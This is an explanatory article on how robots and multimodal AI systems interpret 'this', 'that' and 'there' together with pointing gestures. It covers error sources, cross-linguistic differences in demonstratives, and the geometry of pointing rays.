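# Errors in Resolving "This", "That" and "There" in Robot and Multimodal Instruction Following

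## What deictic reference is and where it can go wrong

Deictic reference is the use of words such as "this", "that", "here" and "there" to pick out something in the speakers' surroundings. The words themselves describe almost nothing, so someone who hears "put that there" over the telephone cannot carry out the request, while someone in the same kitchen who can see the speaker's hand and the things on the counter usually can. People routinely instruct each other this way, and they now give robots and camera-equipped assistants the same kind of instruction. A machine that gets the reference wrong may move or throw away something the speaker never meant.

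A *deictic expression* is a word, such as "this", "that" or "there", whose reference depends on the situation in which someone says it. Its *referent* is the object, place or person the speaker means. *Reference resolution* means finding the referent from the words, the gesture, the speaker's gaze and the scene. If a robot acts on an object or place other than the referent, that is a *wrong-target action*.

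*Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) treats "this", "that" and "there" as the simplest deictic expressions, which direct a listener's attention to concrete things nearby. The same words can also refer back to something in the conversation, which is called anaphoric reference. In "I've washed the blue mug, put that away", "that" refers to the mug just mentioned, so a robot that looked for a pointing hand to identify the object would be looking for the wrong evidence.

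Two kinds of AI model now do much of this work. A *multimodal language model* takes images or video as well as text, so a user can give it a photograph of a person pointing at a shelf and ask which box the person means. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Instead of pointing by hand, the user can sometimes click on the object in the robot's camera image, as in *DeicticVLA* (2026).

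### How much the words leave out

Speakers tend to use short deictic phrases when they can gesture and longer descriptions when they cannot. Gross (2016), in *Inter- and Intra-speaker Variation in Multi-modal Task Descriptions*, measured how often a speaker's words alone were not enough to identify the object. The study used recordings of people teaching a manual task to another person in German. In one task, 22 teachers each moved a two-handled board together with the learner. In another, 16 teachers joined two parts of a tube and fitted it into holders while the learner watched. Two annotators marked which object the teacher meant at each reference. The words alone were not enough to identify the object for 78.76% of the references in the board task and 88.64% in the tube task.

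At the start of one board session, for example, the teacher called the board "this thing here" and explained that the learner's end should finish on the teacher's side and the teacher's end "over there". The teacher made six gestures while saying this one sentence. One pointed at the board, one acted out the turn, and four pointed at where the handles were and where they would end up. Without these gestures, a transcript of the sentence would be almost useless to a robot.

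Under Gross's strict test, a phrase passed only if it contained the right noun and any adjectives needed to tell similar objects apart, so "the green and yellow one" did not pass. A looser test would lower the percentages, but probably not by much, because so many of the phrases had no descriptive content. Of 92 references to the board, 58 were pronouns, and one teacher used only pronouns for it.

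An underspecified phrase does not always cause a misunderstanding. When two people have one large board between them, "it" is rarely ambiguous. The tube task was harder because it involved seven objects, some of which differed only in colour or position. Gross found that earlier mentions, pointing and gaze helped make 75.22% of references resolvable in the board task, but only 50% in the tube task. To resolve the rest, a listener would need other evidence, such as which object the teacher was holding.

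People seem to speak somewhat more carefully to a robot. Gross also had 12 recordings in which the learner was a robot, and there the teachers named the objects more often and gestured more, but used words like "here" about as much as with human learners. The percentages from the human pairs may therefore be somewhat high for robots, though 12 recordings are too few to be sure.

*PoseRefer* (Deichler, 2026) covers about 4,200 references to objects from 6.7 hours of conversation between pairs of people in virtual rooms. Pronominal phrases such as "that one" made up 48% of these references. About 45% of the references came without a clear pointing gesture, so a robot that relied on pointing would have little information about which object was meant in those cases.

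### Put-That-There

Machines that accept such instructions go back to a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980). The user sat in an office-sized room facing a wall-sized screen, with a magnetic position sensor strapped to one wrist. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of at most 120 words. By talking and pointing, the user could create coloured circles, squares and diamonds on the screen, then move, copy, change or delete them.

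Bolt's system matched the gesture to the word by reading where the user was pointing at the moment the recogniser registered "there". Bolt called the word a "voice button" because it did the job of a mouse click. The user could say "create a blue square", pause for as long as necessary, and then say "there" to complete the command. "That" worked in the same way and meant whatever shape the user was pointing at, so the user did not need to know its name.

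The setting removed most of the ways this could fail. A small white x on the screen continuously showed the measured pointing position, and the user could correct it before speaking. The computer had drawn every shape, so it could not overlook one. The chosen shape faded briefly to show that the command had reached it, and if a square landed slightly out of place, the user could move it afterwards. Speech was the weak point. *Put-that-there*, by Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, starts from the assumption that speech recognition hardware would never be completely accurate, and the version it describes could ask the user a spoken question when the input was ambiguous.

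When researchers moved the problem from the screen to physical objects, they no longer had a cursor to rely on, and the difficulties changed. *Working with robots and objects* (2006), which presents a framework for reference resolution on two humanoid robots, lists identical objects, objects close together and the limited precision of pointing as difficulties.

### From the words to the action

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "put that there", pointing first at a mug and then at a shelf. A robot must complete several steps before it can move the mug, and each can fail in a different way. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) describes a system that makes most of these steps explicit, so it is a useful guide to them.

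A speech recogniser turns the spoken instruction into text. A mistake here affects every later step, but "put that there" is easy to transcribe. It is difficult to interpret because it doesn't name the object or the location.

**Noticing the gesture.** The robot must detect from video when the person is pointing. Lu and colleagues accept a moment only if the index finger is fairly straight, the fingertip has stayed slow for three observations in a row and the depth camera has a valid reading for the hand. A quick flick of the finger towards the shelf would fail the speed test. This is a *missed gesture*, and the robot then has only the words to interpret. Looser thresholds would catch the flick, but they would also let in hands that are just passing by.

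**Estimating the direction.** The robot calculates where the person is pointing from the position of the hand, and often of the eyes. It can get a *wrong direction* even when the camera works well. Lu and colleagues note that people vary in how they point and that sensors add noise, so the intended object may not lie exactly on the calculated line.

**Matching each gesture to its word.** "Put that there" contains two deictic expressions and, in this example, comes with two gestures. Lu and colleagues first use a language model to determine from the instruction whether the system needs to search for one target or two. If the robot then matches the gesture for "there", which points at the shelf, to the word "that", it makes a *wrong pairing* and looks on the shelf for an object to pick up.

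Speakers make this mistake more likely when they point at one thing while referring to another. In Gross's board task, 34.78% of the pointing gestures aimed at the place where the board was to go while the teacher was referring to the board itself. That percentage comes from a small number of gestures, since pointing accompanied only a minority of the references, but any rule that pairs a word with whatever the hand is doing at the same instant would misread them. Bolt's voice button used such a rule, and it worked because users could see the cursor and wait for it.

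Newer systems also make timing errors. *EDITH* (2026) describes a robot guided by a person's gaze and video from a camera they wear. One part of the system picks the relevant moments of the video and states the subtask, and another moves the robot. To separate their errors, the researchers had a human take over the first part. On average, the first part caused more failures than the second, mostly because it picked a moment slightly before or after the right one. Requests in quick succession were a particular problem.

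The robot needs a list of things the person could mean. In MIGU, a multimodal language model proposes objects and regions, draws a box around each and attaches a confidence score. Lu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the intended target is somewhere in the robot's picture of the scene. If the person means a mug that stands behind the kettle and is missing from the list, the mug is a *candidate never detected*, and choosing more carefully among the listed objects cannot fix the error. The robot's output may also show little uncertainty, because the probabilities of the listed candidates must add up to one and the mug's share goes to the other objects.

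**Choosing an object and a place.** The robot now combines the evidence and picks the most probable candidate. It can make a *wrong choice* even when the right object is on the list. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports 70 trials per method on a real robot. In these trials, linking the instruction to the wrong object was the main cause of failure for every method, while the object detector failed only occasionally. The instructions used words without pointing, so the trials do not show how often a missed or misdirected gesture would cause a failure.

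Places can be harder to identify than objects because a place has no outline. In one of Lu and colleagues' demonstrations, a person asked the robot to put down a cup and pointed to where it should go. The pointing geometry alone gave substantial probability to the floor and to spots near a trash can. The result shifted to the left side of a table only because the language model gave tables a higher probability as places for cups. This was correct here, but it would have made an error more likely if the person had wanted the cup on the floor.

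This is also the last point at which a clarification question can prevent the error, before the robot starts to move.

**Acting.** Time passes between choosing an object and grasping it, particularly if the robot has to cross the room. If someone moves or replaces the mug in the meantime, the robot is working from a *stale reference*. Lu and colleagues' mobile robot looks at the target again once it has driven into position, which helps it plan the grasp. It does not reconsider which object the person meant, because that choice is already a fixed part of the plan.

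A robot can act on the wrong object even when the reference is correct and current. In the trials of *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, the robot sometimes chose the right object but grasped its neighbour because the objects were tightly packed.

Errors in resolving deictic reference are hard to spot. *I-FailSense* (2025) discusses a list of robot failures in which six types are control faults, such as an incomplete grasp, and one is "wrong target object". A failed grasp is often obvious because the gripper comes up empty. But a robot that smoothly places the wrong mug on the shelf appears to have succeeded, and only someone who compares the action with what the speaker wanted would notice the mistake.

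### A robot vacuum that goes where a person points

This kind of instruction is now used in ordinary homes. In August 2026 the maker of the Matic robot vacuum introduced Matic Cues, which lets the owner point at a mess and say "Hey Matic, clean this" (Vasanth, 2026, *The Robot That Understands Your Family*, company blog). The robot detects the gesture on board, and Google's Gemini model interprets the spoken command.

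For Gizmodo's *Matic’s Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now*, a reviewer tried the feature for a few days with cornmeal on the kitchen floor and scraps of paper on a rug. The robot cleaned both spots. When it needed a better view of the reviewer, it backed away or prompted the reviewer to step back. The reviewer noticed that the robot cleaned the patch of floor at the end of the gesture without recognising the mess.

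This makes the task much easier than the one with the mug and the shelf. There is one deictic expression and one gesture, and the robot has no list of objects to choose from. An imprecise gesture also matters less because the robot cleans an area, not a point. *Роботы-пылесосы теперь понимают команду «вон там грязно»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the area is larger when the owner points from standing height, and that an owner who wants a small patch cleaned has to crouch and point from close by. If the robot still misses, usually the only harm is that it cleans the floor next to the dirty patch instead.

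Neither the company's post nor the review gives a success rate, and a few days in one apartment is weak evidence. The reviewer found one weakness, in the command to follow a person. The robot easily lost track of the reviewer at corners and near chairs, where it tended to switch from the reviewer's legs to the chair's.

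## What the words "this", "that" and "there" tell a listener

In English, "this" suggests something near the speaker and "that" something farther away, so the word gives a robot a little evidence about the object's location before it looks at the speaker's hand. The usefulness of this evidence depends on whether speakers choose between the two words based on distance, and researchers disagree about that.

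### Distance, reach and attention

In *This and That Revisited*, Peeters and Özyürek (2016) describe the traditional account as egocentric, with speakers choosing "this" or "that" by judging an object's distance from their own body. They argue instead that speaker and listener jointly establish what counts as near, and that physical distance is only one factor. In Turkish, one of their examples, speakers use *şu* for an object the listener is not yet looking at and *o* for one the listener is already looking at, so the word for the same cup can change once the listener looks at it.

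The review also covers experiments that recorded listeners' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG). In one set, people saw a scene with a speaker, a hearer and an object, heard a phrase such as "this cat" and judged whether the word fitted. Their judgments depended on the object's distance from the speaker, but their EEG also varied with whether the speaker and hearer were both looking at the object. In another experiment, people saw a picture of someone pointing at one of two objects. When both objects lay between the person pointing and the viewer, "that" took more effort to process than "this", however far the object was from the speaker. These results show that listeners expect "this" and "that" to mark more than distance, but not how often a listener would pick the wrong object.

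In a third account, the main factor is whether the speaker can reach the object. Coventry, Gudde and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints*, tested 874 speakers of 29 languages at a table more than three metres long. An experimenter sat beside or opposite the speaker and placed a coloured shape within the speaker's reach, in the middle of the table, or at the far end. The speaker pointed at it and named it with a phrase such as "this black cross", believing the study was about memory.

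Every language had a word that speakers used mainly for things within reach. On average, 74% of its uses were for objects within reach, 18% for objects in the middle and 8% for objects at the far end. The listener's position made a difference in only eight languages, and the effects were small. There were no test positions between 50 cm and 150 cm, so these results alone cannot show whether speakers chose the word based on reach or just distance. Earlier English experiments provide better evidence for reach, because people who pointed with a stick used "this" for things as far away as the end of the stick.

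The table may encourage people to think about distance. Peeters, Krahmer and Maes (2020), in *A conceptual framework for the study of demonstrative reference*, point out that the table's coloured dots make distance the most obvious difference between trials, and that the task involves no real conversation. They describe a Danish experiment in which speakers working alone chose the "near" word by distance from their pointing hand, but when a partner needed the information, the choice depended on where the partner was.

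Peeters and colleagues also list influences other than position, including whether the object is visible, who owns it and how the speaker feels about it. Someone may say "throw that away" about a mouldy sandwich within easy reach because they find it disgusting. A robot that took "that" to mean "out of reach" would leave the sandwich and look for something farther off.

### How far the word narrows the choice

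Counts from *Spatial Demonstratives and Perspective Taking in English and Japanese* (Gudde, Collier and Coventry, 2026) can be used to estimate how much a listener learns from the demonstrative alone. When English speakers sat beside the experimenter, who placed all the objects, they said "this" for 72% of the objects within reach, 17% of those in the middle of the table and 9% of those at the far end.

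A robot must do the reverse and infer the object's position from the word. Objects appeared equally often in each region, so the same counts can be used for this. When a speaker said "this", the object was within reach 73% of the time. "That" was much less informative, since the object was at the far end 45% of the time, in the middle 41% and within reach 14%. A listener who always guessed the most likely region for the word would have been right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing at random.

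Even a correct guess would narrow the location only to a third of the table. If four mugs are within the speaker's reach, "this mug" does not indicate which one the speaker means.

These figures come from trials with one object on the table, and the experimenters encouraged participants to use all the available words. With several objects, distance becomes relative. *Interpreting Estonian Demonstratives* (Reile, Averin and Põldver, 2020) tested listeners instead of speakers. Sixty Estonians looked at pictures of a table with three green bricks, heard instructions such as "take that brick from there" and clicked on a brick or a box meaning "do not know".

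When all three bricks were equally far away, the listeners chose "do not know" in 28% to 43% of trials, depending on the picture and the part of Estonia they came from. When some bricks were near and others far, they chose it in only 8% to 10%. Some instructions mixed "near" and "far" words by design, which probably made them harder to interpret than ordinary speech.

In one picture all three bricks were near, but one was slightly farther back. Listeners who heard "that brick from there" tended to choose the farther one. A robot that used arm's length as a fixed boundary between "this" and "that" would have found no brick matching the instruction.

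### Languages with three words

About 40% of languages have three demonstratives where English has two. Spanish has *este*, *ese* and *aquel*, and Japanese has *kono*, *sono* and *ano*. Textbooks often describe such a set as near, middle and far. Another common description of the Japanese set is that *kono* marks things near the speaker, *sono* things near the listener and *ano* things far from both.

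Gudde and colleagues found that Japanese speakers do some of each. The table below uses their counts from 34 speakers to show where the object was when the speaker said each word.

| Word | Listener's seat | Within speaker's reach | Middle | Far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kono* | beside speaker | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| *kono* | opposite speaker | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| *sono* | beside speaker | 6% | 80% | 14% |
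| *sono* | opposite speaker | 4% | 63% | 33% |
| *ano* | beside speaker | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| *ano* | opposite speaker | 2% | 31% | 67% |

When the listener sat opposite, the far end of the table was within the listener's reach, and speakers used *sono* for objects there much more often. However, only five of the 34 speakers always used *sono* for an object in front of the listener, and 16 never did. In a second experiment, where speaker and listener took turns placing the objects, a quarter of the speakers always used *sono* for such objects. English speakers in that experiment also said "this" slightly more often for objects in front of a listener who sat opposite (11%, against 6% when the listener sat beside them).

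A system that assumes the English contrast between "this" and "that" will translate both *sono* and *ano* as "that". Suppose a Japanese speaker facing a robot uses *sono* for a cup beside the robot's gripper. Translating *sono* as "that" removes the hint that the cup may be close to the robot, so the word could equally refer to a cup on a shelf behind the robot.

Based on the same counts, someone who guessed the likeliest region for each of the three words would be right 75% of the time with the listener opposite the speaker, and 81% with the listener beside the speaker. Merging *sono* and *ano* lowers both figures to 64%. Assuming that *sono* always means "near the listener" would also cause errors, because nearly half of these speakers never used it that way.

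Spanish speakers' use of *este* ("this") varies with the situation. In everyday face-to-face conversation, researchers have observed Spanish speakers using it for almost anything between the two people, even things close to the listener. In experiments at a table, speakers used it mainly for objects within their own reach. Peeters and colleagues compare these findings, which seem to contradict each other, and suggest that people in conversation develop a sense of shared space that the table task does not allow. This is plausible, but they propose it as a framework and do not test it.

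These words may also carry information about what the listener is attending to, as Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2024) argue in *Demonstratives as attention tools*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Words like 'this' and 'that' act as attention tools across languages*, speakers of languages with three such words used the middle one, such as Spanish *ese*, to signal that both people were already attending to the object. If so, a Spanish speaker's choice of word could depend on where the robot's camera seems to be pointing.

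A language can also have fewer contrasts than English. In northern Estonia, *see* means both "this" and "that", and the words for "here" and "there" express the distance. Reile and colleagues found that when the two kinds of word conflicted in an instruction, northern listeners relied on the word for "here" or "there", while southern listeners, who also have a separate word for "that", used both kinds. A robot that translated the northern *see* as "this" would look near the speaker even though the word doesn't indicate distance.

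Designers can build the local language's demonstratives into a robot from the start. *Natural Deictic Communication between Humans and Robots* (Sugiyama, Kanda and colleagues, 2008) describes a robot model based on the three Japanese demonstrative pronouns *kore*, *sore* and *are*, along with pointing and information about the objects.

### "That" picks out an object, "there" a place

To follow "Put that there", a listener must find an object and then a place, and people interpret pointing at an object differently from pointing at a place. In *That and There*, Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues (2020) recruited people online and showed them animated videos of a robot arm that pointed at a mug on a table and then at the spot where the mug should go. In most of the videos, a voice said "Put that there". The viewers then saw a picture of a result and judged it correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The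 researchers collected more than 7,290 responses.

The researchers varied how far the arm's aim was from the mug or from the final position, drawing these positions from pointing cones (regions around the line of the arm) that were 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees wide. Viewers overwhelmingly accepted the mug as the intended object even when the aim was poor, but they more often called an inexact destination incorrect or ambiguous. The difference was statistically significant (χ² = 13.89, p = 0.00096) and remained when the researchers removed the speech, swapped the start and end positions or used a different robot arm.

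The mug was easy partly because it was the only one on the table. In trials with two mugs, viewers tended to call the gesture ambiguous when the mugs' distances from the spot being pointed at differed by less than about 10 cm. As the difference grew, they chose the nearer mug more often.

Alikhani and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let x* be the point where the line from the arm meets the table, and let θ be the distance from x* to the nearest candidate. A candidate x remains a possible meaning if

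d(x, x*) ≤ θ + ε

where d is distance and ε is the smallest difference that matters, about 10 cm here. If one mug is 15 cm from x* and another is 20 cm away, both remain possible and the gesture is ambiguous. If the second mug is 40 cm away, only the first remains.

For "there", every point on the table is a candidate, including x* itself, so θ is zero and only places within about 10 cm qualify. An aim that is 15 cm off can therefore be accurate enough to identify a lone mug but still lead the robot to put it down in the wrong place.

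Listeners use common sense to narrow down the possible places. In one test, the arm pointed at the edge of a stack of boxes, where another box would fall off. When viewers were shown pictures of where the new box might go, 9 of 30 accepted it at the edge and 26 of 30 accepted it resting safely on top. When the researchers told viewers that the scene had no gravity, 24 of 30 accepted the edge and 12 of 30 accepted the top.

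In this study, people interpreted a robot's gesture on a flat screen, so the 10 cm figure should not be applied to a robot interpreting a person's gesture in a real kitchen. The difference between objects and places probably still applies, because it depends on how many candidates there are, not on who is pointing.

Errors with "there" are harder to count because the word refers to a place rather than an object. If someone asks for the blue mug, the robot either picks it up or doesn't. But if it puts the mug down 8 cm from the spot the person had in mind, that counts as a success under a 10 cm tolerance and a failure under a 5 cm one. Neither tolerance is right everywhere, because an 8 cm error hardly matters on an empty counter but may send the mug off a narrow shelf.

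Speakers often mean a region rather than a point. Diessel and Coventry (2020), in *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*, note that "here" can refer to a spot on someone's leg, a room or the whole of London. Hato, Satake and colleagues (2010) found that a robot referred to regions more efficiently when it simulated how people divide up a space. In a fair test of "there", researchers would ask the speaker which area was acceptable and report the result separately from the error rate for objects.

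### When the pointed object is only a landmark

People sometimes point at one thing to identify another. Suppose a user clicks on a kettle in the robot's camera image and says "pick up the tea next to this". "This" refers to the kettle, but the whole phrase "the tea next to this" refers to the tea.

*DeicticVLA* uses a segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, to turn a click into a region of pixels. In this example, the region would cover the kettle. A robot that always grasped the marked object would pick up the kettle, which might be full of boiling water. This would be a wrong-target action even though the robot had correctly identified what "this" referred to, and a test that checked only whether it had found the clicked object would record a success.

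The robot has to find the kettle first and then search around it for tea. Any distance information in "this" applies to the kettle, so the tea may well be out of the speaker's reach. "Next to" has no fixed boundary. If there is a box of tea on each side of the kettle, a more accurate click on the kettle would not help the robot choose between them. It would need a further description or have to ask which box the speaker means.

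## How a pointing hand is turned into a location, and why it misses

To carry out "put that there", a robot has to convert the image of an arm into a line through the room. This line is the *pointing ray*. It starts at one point on the speaker's body, passes through another, and continues until it reaches a surface or comes close to an object. Designers have used several pairs of points:

- from the eye, or the middle of the head, to the fingertip or hand
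- from the shoulder to the wrist or fingertip
- from the elbow to the wrist, which gives the direction of the forearm
- along the index finger alone.

If the speaker bends an elbow or a wrist, the shoulder, forearm and finger lines no longer line up. The eye line differs from the others even when the arm is straight, because the eyes are higher than the shoulder.

### From a camera image to a ray

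Most systems start with a *pose estimator*, a neural network that finds joints and facial features in an image. Google's MediaPipe, for example, marks 33 points on the body. Each point has a column u and a row v in the image, but these do not show how far away it is. A depth camera measures that distance, Z. Software can then calculate how far the point is to the left or right of the camera:

X = (u − c) × Z / f

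Here c is the column at the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. The same calculation with rows gives the height. Two points located this way define the ray.

Sassali and Pieters (2025), in *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, extended the line from the shoulder S through the wrist W until it met a table. The point where it lands is

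P = S + t(W − S)

For a horizontal table, t is the shoulder's height above the table divided by the drop from shoulder to wrist. If the shoulder is 60 cm above the table, and the wrist is 20 cm lower than the shoulder and 50 cm in front of it, t is 3 and the ray lands 150 cm in front of the shoulder. If the camera's estimate of the wrist's position is 1 cm too high, the ray lands at 158 cm, which may be enough to reach the next object.

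Sassali and Pieters averaged successive readings to steady the result. Their system missed marked points on the table by 3.0 to 3.3 cm on average with the right hand and 6.4 to 6.7 cm with the left. These are good results, but they come from one right-handed tester at a small table.

The same tester then pointed at four bolts arranged in a square. For the two bolts that tested the right hand most fairly, the system always chose correctly when the bolts were at least 6 cm apart. At 4 cm and 2 cm, it never chose either one correctly. It picked other bolts correctly at 2 cm, but only because the ray tended to overshoot toward them. A test with few objects can therefore make a biased ray look accurate.

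Places were harder to identify. The system always identified a square 20 cm wide, but when people pointed with the right hand, it identified a 10 cm square in only 73% of attempts and a 5 cm square in 21%.

Distance from the camera adds to the error, because a faraway hand covers only a few pixels and some of the depth readings around it belong to the wall behind it. Azari, Lim and Vaughan (2019), in *Commodifying Pointing in HRI*, tried to discard these background readings before drawing a line from face to hand. The angle of the line was still off by up to 10 degrees, and the error grew as the person moved away from the camera. When two users pointed at marks on the floor, the average miss was 14 to 22 cm at distances of up to 4.5 m and 48 cm at 5.5 m.

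Robots without a depth camera can estimate depth from a single colour image. Hajdúch and Kocur (2026), in *Pointing-Based Object Recognition*, did this with photographs of five people and chose the object closest in angle to the line from shoulder to wrist. Depth was particularly useful when one object stood behind another, since a line drawn on a flat image can cross both. In such scenes, estimated depth raised accuracy from 55% to 68% with one object detector.

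A general-purpose pose estimator may also be too crude for pointing. *Recognition and Estimation of Human Finger Pointing with an RGB Camera* (Bamani, Nissinman and colleagues, 2023) reports that standard estimators misjudged the pointing direction by about 28 degrees. The paper's own network, trained on images of pointing arms, had an average error below 2 degrees.

### Pointers and onlookers follow different lines

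Even a perfect measurement of the arm can give the wrong location, because people point by putting a fingertip between their eye and the target. Someone watching from the side tends to extend the line of the arm instead.

Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020), in *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, tested whether this difference comes from the person's role or their viewpoint. Twenty-four women wore virtual reality headsets and saw a virtual woman facing a screen 2 m away. In some blocks, they moved her arm to point at a disc on the screen. In others, her arm was already pointing, and they moved the disc to where they thought she meant. They did both tasks from her viewpoint and from 3.5 m to her right.

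The viewpoint mattered much more than the role. When participants saw the gesture from the pointer's viewpoint, the line from eye to fingertip fitted the results closely in both tasks. When they saw it from the side, they judged the same gesture to be aimed higher. The line from shoulder to fingertip then fitted the vertical results reasonably well, but neither line fitted the left–right results well.

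To see how large the difference can be, suppose a speaker's eyes are 160 cm above the floor and the shoulder is at 135 cm. The speaker points at a jar 200 cm away on a shelf 100 cm high, with the fingertip 60 cm in front of the body.

The line from eye to jar drops 60 cm over 200 cm, so after 60 cm it has dropped 18 cm. This puts the fingertip at 142 cm, 7 cm above the shoulder, so the arm slopes upwards even though the jar is well below the shoulder. If the line from shoulder to fingertip keeps rising 7 cm every 60 cm, it reaches about 158 cm at a distance of 200 cm, which is 58 cm above the jar. A robot that used this line might take something from the shelf above.

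If E is the height of the eye, S the height of the shoulder, D the distance to the target and r the distance from body to fingertip, the error is

(E − S) × (D/r − 1)

The error does not depend on the target's height. With the same body and reach, the shoulder line would pass 17 cm above a target 1 m away and 100 cm above one 3 m away.

Human onlookers usually make smaller errors than this. In *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents* (Herbort and Kunde, 2015), 64 students both pointed at targets and interpreted pictures of someone pointing. When interpreting, they extended the line of the arm along a curve that bent towards shoulder height. Herbort and Kunde explain this as a compromise between the line of the arm and an expectation that targets are near shoulder height. The farther away the target, the less reliable the line becomes and the more onlookers rely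 on the expectation.

In the example, this would pull the onlooker's guess down from 158 cm towards 135 cm. A longer reach would also reduce the error. *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures?* (Herbort and Kunde, 2016) describes a later experiment with real pairs of people, in which uninstructed onlookers placed targets about 21 cm too high on average across distances of 1, 2 and 3 m.

A robot watching from the side can avoid the onlooker's error by calculating the line from the speaker's eye to their finger, if its camera can see the speaker's face and hand. But it could learn that error if its developers trained it on labels from people who watched videos of pointing and guessed the target.

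### How accurate people can be

Bangerter and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Accuracy in Detecting Referents of Pointing Gestures Unaccompanied by Language*, obtained more favourable results. An earlier study, which used only six targets, had concluded that people can tell which target someone is pointing at only if the targets are at least 15 degrees apart. In response, Bangerter and Oppenheimer used a line of 70 small numbered boxes on a wall. One person pointed while another, in the next chair, wrote down a number.

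The guesses were off by an average of 3.5 degrees when the line of boxes was horizontal and 2.5 degrees when it was vertical. When one of the researchers did the pointing in a further experiment, the averages were 2.5 and 1.8 degrees, respectively. Hiding the pointer's head, body and upper arm behind a board did not make the guesses worse.

These figures measure *bias*, the average error, in which misses on opposite sides of the target can partly cancel out. Someone who guessed 10 cm too far left and then 10 cm too far right would have no bias but would have chosen the wrong box both times. The guessers also sat beside the pointer, with the backs of their chairs only 168 cm from the wall, so they saw the arm from close to the pointer's position. A robot facing the speaker across a room has a very different view. Still, the experiments show that people can judge the direction of a pointing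 arm fairly precisely.

An informal check in the same paper found another source of error. Seven people, including the researchers, lined up a laser pointer with a target by eye and then switched it on. The beam missed by 1.2 cm on average when they used the arm closer to their dominant eye and by 3.3 cm when they used the other arm. An eye–finger ray that starts midway between the eyes will therefore be slightly off for most people.

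Krause and Herbort (2024), in *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, found that one fixed adjustment for height and another for left and right would not be enough to correct human-like errors. They analysed the judgements of 22 people who saw 15 gestures, aimed at a wall at three distances, from behind the pointer and from the side.

The arm's horizontal direction affected how high people thought it was pointing, and its vertical direction affected their left–right judgements. When people viewed the arm from behind, they judged an upward gesture to be higher if the arm also pointed to the right. When they viewed it from the side, they judged it to be pointing highest when it pointed straight ahead. The judgements did not follow a straight line as the wall moved farther away, and they did not always bend towards shoulder height as they had in the earlier pictures. A correction that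 works from one viewing position may therefore make the error worse from another.

### Which ray works best

Bamani and colleagues compared three pointing lines using motion capture, which removes most of the camera error. Seven people pointed at a target while standing, sitting and crouching. On average, the forearm line passed 49 cm from the target, the index-finger line 33 cm and the eye–finger line 16 cm. The forearm line missed by so much because people often bend their wrists when they point.

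The researchers had told participants to look at the target, which probably favoured the eye line. They still built their own system around the finger, partly because using the eye line requires the camera to see both the head and the hand.

*Find it like a dog* (Pelgrim, He and colleagues, 2024) compared five rays using MediaPipe and a depth camera. Six dog owners pointed out which of four cups hid a treat, in 72 trials altogether. Three of the owners also pointed at cups for a person, in 36 trials. The table shows how far from the cup each ray landed on average, and an accuracy score that gives partial credit if the right cup was the system's second or later choice.

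| Ray | Miss, pointing for a dog | Score, pointing for a dog | Score, pointing for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye to wrist | 52 cm | 97% | 100% |
| Nose to wrist | 51 cm | 96% | 100% |
| Shoulder to wrist | 57 cm | 94% | 100% |
| Elbow to wrist | 87 cm | 93% | 99% |
| Gaze alone | 271 cm | 52% | 57% |

The four rays that used the arm scored similarly, and with so few people the differences between them mean little. Gaze alone was clearly worse, though the researchers noticed that many owners had already looked back at the dog or person by the time they pointed.

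The scores are high even though the best rays missed by half a metre, which suggests that the cups were far enough apart for that error not to matter. The same rays would probably often select the wrong mug on a kitchen counter. The researchers also hand-picked the video frame in which each person was pointing, so the scores do not include failures to notice a gesture. The dogs went to the right cup first in 37% of trials.

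One possible reason the eye line did no better than the shoulder line here is that Pelgrim and colleagues used the wrist instead of the fingertip, which is smaller and harder to detect. If the wrist in the jar example is 42 cm in front of the body and about 140 cm high, a line from the eye through the wrist reaches the shelf at about 65 cm, some 35 cm too low. Changing from fingertip to wrist therefore replaces one error with another, so a designer who reads that the "eye–hand line" is best needs to know which part of the hand the researchers measured.

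No single line locates the referent for every gesture. In *CAPE*, Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) observed that the referent is often on the line from head to fingertip but sometimes closer to the line from wrist to fingertip. They trained one model on each line and combined the results. *AD-DINO* (2024) adds that neither the eye–finger line nor the arm line works reliably for things very close to the speaker, because people adjust their arms to the space they have.

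### When a small angle means the wrong object

An error in the angle of the ray has more effect at a greater distance. If the ray is off by an angle θ and the target is a distance D away, the sideways error is

D × tan θ

At 3 m, an error of 5 degrees moves the ray about 26 cm to the side. The table shows this shift for other angles and distances, including the 28-degree error that Bamani and colleagues measured for standard pose estimators.

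| Angular error | Target at 1 m | Target at 2 m | Target at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 3 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
| 5° | 9 cm | 17 cm | 26 cm |
| 10° | 18 cm | 35 cm | 53 cm |
| 28° | 53 cm | 106 cm | 160 cm |

Whether this makes the robot act on the wrong object depends on how far apart the objects are. Suppose a row of mugs stands on a table with 20 cm between their centres, and the robot chooses the mug nearest the ray. It will pick a neighbour once the sideways error passes 10 cm. That takes an angular error of almost 6 degrees at 1 m, but less than 2 degrees at 3 m. Even the 2.5-degree bias in Bangerter and Oppenheimer's further experiment would amount to 13 cm at 3 m.

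Errors along the floor can be larger still. If a ray starts at a height of 135 cm and should reach the floor 3 m away, pointing it 5 degrees too high makes it land 87 cm too far away, and pointing it 5 degrees too low makes it land 59 cm too close. The same error to the left or right would move it only 26 cm. A robot told to clean "there" is therefore more likely to misjudge the distance than the direction.

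### The pointing cone

A robot that chooses the object nearest to the pointing ray will always have an answer, even if the ray passes midway between two mugs. A *pointing cone* allows for error by treating everything within a certain angle of the ray as a possible referent. The cone widens with distance, so it usually contains more objects farther away.

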